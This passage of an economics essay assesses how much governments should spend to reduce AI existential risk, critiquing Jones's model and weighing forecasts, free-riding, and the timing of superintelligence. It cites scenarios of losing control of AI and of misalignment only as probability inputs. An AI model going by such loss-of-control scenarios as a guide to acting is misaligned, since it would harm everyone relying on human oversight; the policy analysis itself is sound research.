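| Baseline probability | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (0.5%) | 23.2% (2%) |
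| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (20%) | 20.8% (80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 7.2% (20%) | 12.5% (80%) |
| VSL | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (5) | 10.2% (20) |

Halving the baseline risk has the same effect as halving the VSL, because the equation uses only their product. Greater effectiveness can raise or lower the amount worth spending, since it is not worth spending much when money does little to reduce the risk, but a smaller sum is enough when it does a lot.

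### What the simulations can and cannot support

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range in which every value was equally likely. The baseline ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and *ξ* from 0 to 99%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Jones chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so the shares of runs reflect those choices, and the 65% figure is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is justified. When Jones widened the range for the baseline to 0–10%, the share of runs with no spending fell from 33% to 13%. If a sceptic narrowed it to 0–0.1%, a rough calculation suggests that share would rise above 90%.

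The condition for spending nothing is more informative than the shares. It is best to spend nothing if even the first dollar does less good than consuming it. Setting *x* to zero in the equation above gives

***αN* × *φδ*<sub>0</sub> × 122 < 1**

With the other inputs at their main values, the left side is 423 × *δ*<sub>0</sub>, so the best spending is zero if the baseline risk is below 0.24% over the decade. Jones uses the simpler approximation *ξT* in place of *αN* and rounds the value of life to 120 years of consumption, which gives a threshold of 0.33%.

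### Ten years of spending counted as one

These results have an accounting problem because people in the model would pay about four times what the risk reduction is worth to them. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk, half a percentage point, would be worth 60% of one year's income. But spending 15.8% of income each year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's income, and it removes only two thirds of that risk.

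The risk function includes the money from all ten years, but the wellbeing term subtracts the sacrifice only once, and the model compares that sacrifice with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. If the sacrifice is counted ten times, as it should be, each of the model's results applies to a baseline risk ten times as high. The best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP at a baseline risk of 5%, 15.8% at a baseline of 10%, and zero at the original 1%. The baseline risk needed to justify any spending rises to 2.4%, or 3.3% with the simpler approximation. In a rough recalculation with the original ranges, the best level is zero in about 85% of the simulations, instead of 33%.

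A check in dollars does not depend on the model's assumptions about wellbeing. Spending 1% of US GDP for one year would cost about $290 billion, or $850 per person. Under the risk function, this spending lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.0035 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $345 to each person, which is less than the $850 cost.

Jones does not make this mistake in the introductory argument. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about 5% of income a year over two decades. But this is the most people should pay to remove the entire risk, and it still has to be multiplied by the share of the risk that the money would remove. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones kept to a recommendation of at least 1% of GDP, now more than $310 billion a year.

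### Which forecasts would justify the spending

The table converts forecasts from earlier sections to a ten-year period, assuming the risk is constant over time. The last column gives the share of the decade's risk that spending $290 billion would have to remove to break even. This values the lives of 340 million Americans at $10 million each, without discounting. In Jones's risk function, spending that amount removes 0.35% of the risk.

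| Source | Original estimate | Chance per decade | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | 0.1% by 2100 | 0.01% | 66% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 17% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 2.2% |
| Median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues | 5% in 100 years | 0.51% | 1.7% |
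| Ord | 10% in a century | 1.05% | 0.8% |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | 25% by 2100 | 3.7% | 0.23% |

The published threshold of 0.24% falls between the superforecasters' estimate and the AI experts', so whether any spending is justified under the model depends on whose forecast is used. If all ten years of spending are counted, only the concerned group's estimate is above the threshold. The last three rows also include outcomes that people survive, and treating those outcomes as the death of everyone overstates the value of the spending. Assuming a constant risk also overstates it, since the tournament's forecasters expected most of the danger to come later.

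The last column suggests a less pessimistic reading. AI experts in the tournament would need to believe that $290 billion removes about 2% of the risk, which many people who work on AI safety would probably accept. There is no more evidence for Jones's assumption that it removes 0.35% than there is for 2%.

### Two very different guesses about what money achieves

Shulman and Thornley assume that spending $400 billion reduces risk by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. That is some 20 to 100 times as large as the reduction in Jones's risk function, where the same sum removes less than 0.005 points. The gap is partly because Shulman and Thornley's package covers three hazards and has a higher baseline risk. But the package also removes a larger share of its baseline risk, at least 5% compared with 0.5% in Jones's model.

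Both analyses can still favour large spending because Jones places a much higher value on each point of risk removed:

- Shulman and Thornley use a lower VSL and a 7% discount rate, and count only five deaths for every nine people. Preventing a certain catastrophe is then worth about $2 million per American, compared with $6.8 million in Jones's model, a factor of 3.5.
- Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption ($56,000 per person) but spending in years of GDP ($85,000), and treats the two as equal. This adds a factor of 1.5.
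- Counting ten years of sacrifice as one adds a factor of ten.

Together these multiply the value of a given risk reduction by about 50, which more than offsets the weaker effect. Without the last factor, the first dollar in Jones's model returns 42 cents. If Shulman and Thornley had used Jones's estimate of effectiveness with their own valuations, their package would have returned about 8 cents per dollar. Both papers conclude that governments should spend much more, but their estimates of the most important input, the effectiveness of that spending, do not support each other.

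The shape of the curve is a further guess. Before introducing the risk function, Jones offers a quick estimate in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its value:

**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

This is Parson's rule from the first section, that the best spending is a fixed fraction of the expected loss. The 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or about $340 billion, which is $34 billion a year for a decade. If that percentage relationship held at every level of spending, the first dollars would be extremely effective, so the best spending would never be zero. With the exponential curve and the same 1% baseline, the best spending is zero once the costs are counted properly. Nobody has data that could distinguish the two curves.

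Some newer expert judgements suggest larger effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked 272 experts for the chance of catastrophic outcomes with and without "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by organisations and governments. With these efforts, the estimate for AI misalignment was 8 percentage points lower, at 9%, a relative risk reduction of 47%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was 10 points lower, at 12%. A catastrophic outcome on the study's severity scale need not mean extinction. But if similar efforts removed 47% of a 1% extinction risk, they would be worth about $16 trillion to Americans. In Jones's model, spending a whole year's GDP, about $29 trillion, removes only 25% of the risk.

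The study does not estimate what those efforts would cost, a gap it shares with the 2025 panel on biological safeguards. The study's experts may also have imagined well-designed measures, whereas a real programme could be badly run. One commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* feared that suddenly spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing, since people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the risk. In Jones's risk function, more spending can only reduce the risk, so the function excludes this possibility.

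### Replies from other economists

In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but doubts the benchmarks. She points out that people who stayed at home during COVID-19 mainly protected themselves, and that a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that pays to prevent human extinction also protects people in countries that paid nothing.

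Under Jones's assumptions, spending $290 billion saves about 12,000 American lives in expectation, worth $117 billion. It also saves about 276,000 lives worldwide, worth about $570 billion at the worldwide VSL of $2.08 million from the asteroid study. The programme therefore passes a benefit-cost test only if the test counts people outside the United States. Each country would gain if all of them paid, but each has a reason to let the others pay.

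Chevalier also looks at what governments pay to prevent a comparable disaster. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on defence against asteroids, and Chevalier guesses that this has halved a risk of 2.4 in a million a year. Over ten years, that reduction implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's figure. The estimate is too low, because it counts a city-destroying asteroid that lands anywhere in the United States as if it killed the whole population. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the value to about $1.2 million, still far below any official VSL. This is good evidence that governments will not spend what Jones recommends. However, officials may simply be neglecting unlikely disasters, so it is only weak evidence against spending that much.

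In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the survey evidence on the baseline probability of catastrophe and asks whether society should use the worst plausible probability instead of a single estimate. Using the worst case is a form of maximin, and it does not clearly favour spending. A government that assumes the worst about the baseline should, for consistency, also assume the worst about how well spending reduces the risk, and in that case the money achieves nothing.

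Lashkari also notes that all AI investment at the time came to about 1% of US GDP. Spending 1% of GDP on safety would therefore have matched it, and the safety field would have struggled to use that much money without hiring people away from other useful work.

### When the safety measure is slower AI

Lashkari's most important objection is that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. If a measure slows AI, its costs include any growth and medical progress people lose by waiting, little of which appears in a government budget. A lower baseline probability of catastrophe therefore shrinks the benefit of a delay, and if the probability is low enough, the delay can cause more deaths than it prevents.

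Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, examined the economic side of this choice. Suppose that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by *g* = 10% a year but carries a *h* = 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. As Lashkari sets out the model, society chooses the number of years *n* to use AI so as to maximise

**e<sup>−*hn*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gn*</sup>)**

The first term is the chance of survival, and the second is wellbeing at the level of consumption reached. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth *g*/*h* = 10 times a year's consumption. A year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, or $250,000, so society should start using AI.

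When it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk is 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk aversion of 3), the ratio reaches ten after 2.4 years, at an accumulated risk of 2.4%. In a related version with a single gamble, Jones reports an acceptable risk of 33% with logarithmic utility, and 2% or less with a risk aversion of 2 or 3.

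If AI also halves death rates through medical progress, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be trading one risk of death for another rather than lives for extra consumption. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by allowing society to pause and work on safety, and by allowing the economy to grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since refusing AI today no longer means giving up its benefits for good.

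In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), counting only people alive now. They have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, launching at once would raise life expectancy only if that chance were below 33%.

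Those limits compare launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, a short delay can be worthwhile at a much lower risk. Let *P* be the probability that a launch today kills everyone, *s* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces *P*, *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *ρ* the discount rate. Setting the gain from a slightly longer wait equal to the loss shows that waiting is better if

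***P* > (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*s* + *m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ*)**

The table applies this formula with a 3% discount rate. The column for 1,400 years agrees with the delays that Bostrom calculates.

| Fall in the risk per year of waiting | Wait if *P* exceeds (1,400 years of life after success) | Wait if *P* exceeds (60 years of life after success) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44% (never launch) | 15% (never launch) |
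| 1% | 37% | 13% |
| 10% | 15% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

These probabilities are conditional on advanced AI arriving, so the closest match is the tournament's follow-up survey, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, launching at once is better in both columns at the superforecasters' 1%. At the experts' 6%, launching is better if AI brings 1,400-year lives, and waiting is better if it brings 60-year lives. At the concerned group's 25%, waiting is better in both columns. Changing the baseline probability can therefore reverse the recommendation here, whereas it would only change the size of an ordinary safety budget.

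The formula probably overstates the harm from a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 implies that about 200 million people die each year, but Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Most people who have 40 years left will survive a one-year pause. Using the actual death rate for that year lowers the 15% in the table to about 5%. However, Bostrom also finds that people should launch sooner if life after success is better as well as longer.

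The very long lives are the least certain input. An official analyst would have to estimate the probability that AI cures ageing, and no record of past outcomes exists for that either. Demanding strong evidence for the catastrophe but none for the cure would be inconsistent. The old and the ill also lose more from a delay than the young, so a population average hides a conflict of interest between these groups.

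Bostrom distinguishes between delays before and after someone builds superintelligence. Before, researchers can only study its weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the actual system, and safety may improve quickly for some months. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best course is to build superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before wide use. This advice depends on developers being willing to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

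In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, has since estimated how much value AI users would lose if development slowed. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and safety research. The scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose worked example has a 75% chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of full-speed progress. In one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then repeats the original path of development, which takes a smaller share of its computers because it owns more by then. This policy lowers the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

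Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also tests a lower baseline risk. Taking computing power from customers early on reduces the services they receive during the 18 months by 11.5%. It lowers a 75% risk to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%. The accumulated danger falls by about half in both cases because, in the model, safety knowledge reduces every later risk by the same proportion.

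If safety research had the same proportional effect on the 0.39% risk per decade implied by the forecasts of the tournament's AI experts, it would still be worth about $6.6 trillion to Americans. But Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and writes that nobody has measured it "in units of hazard". If safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes, keeping risk under the same limit could require years of delay instead of months.
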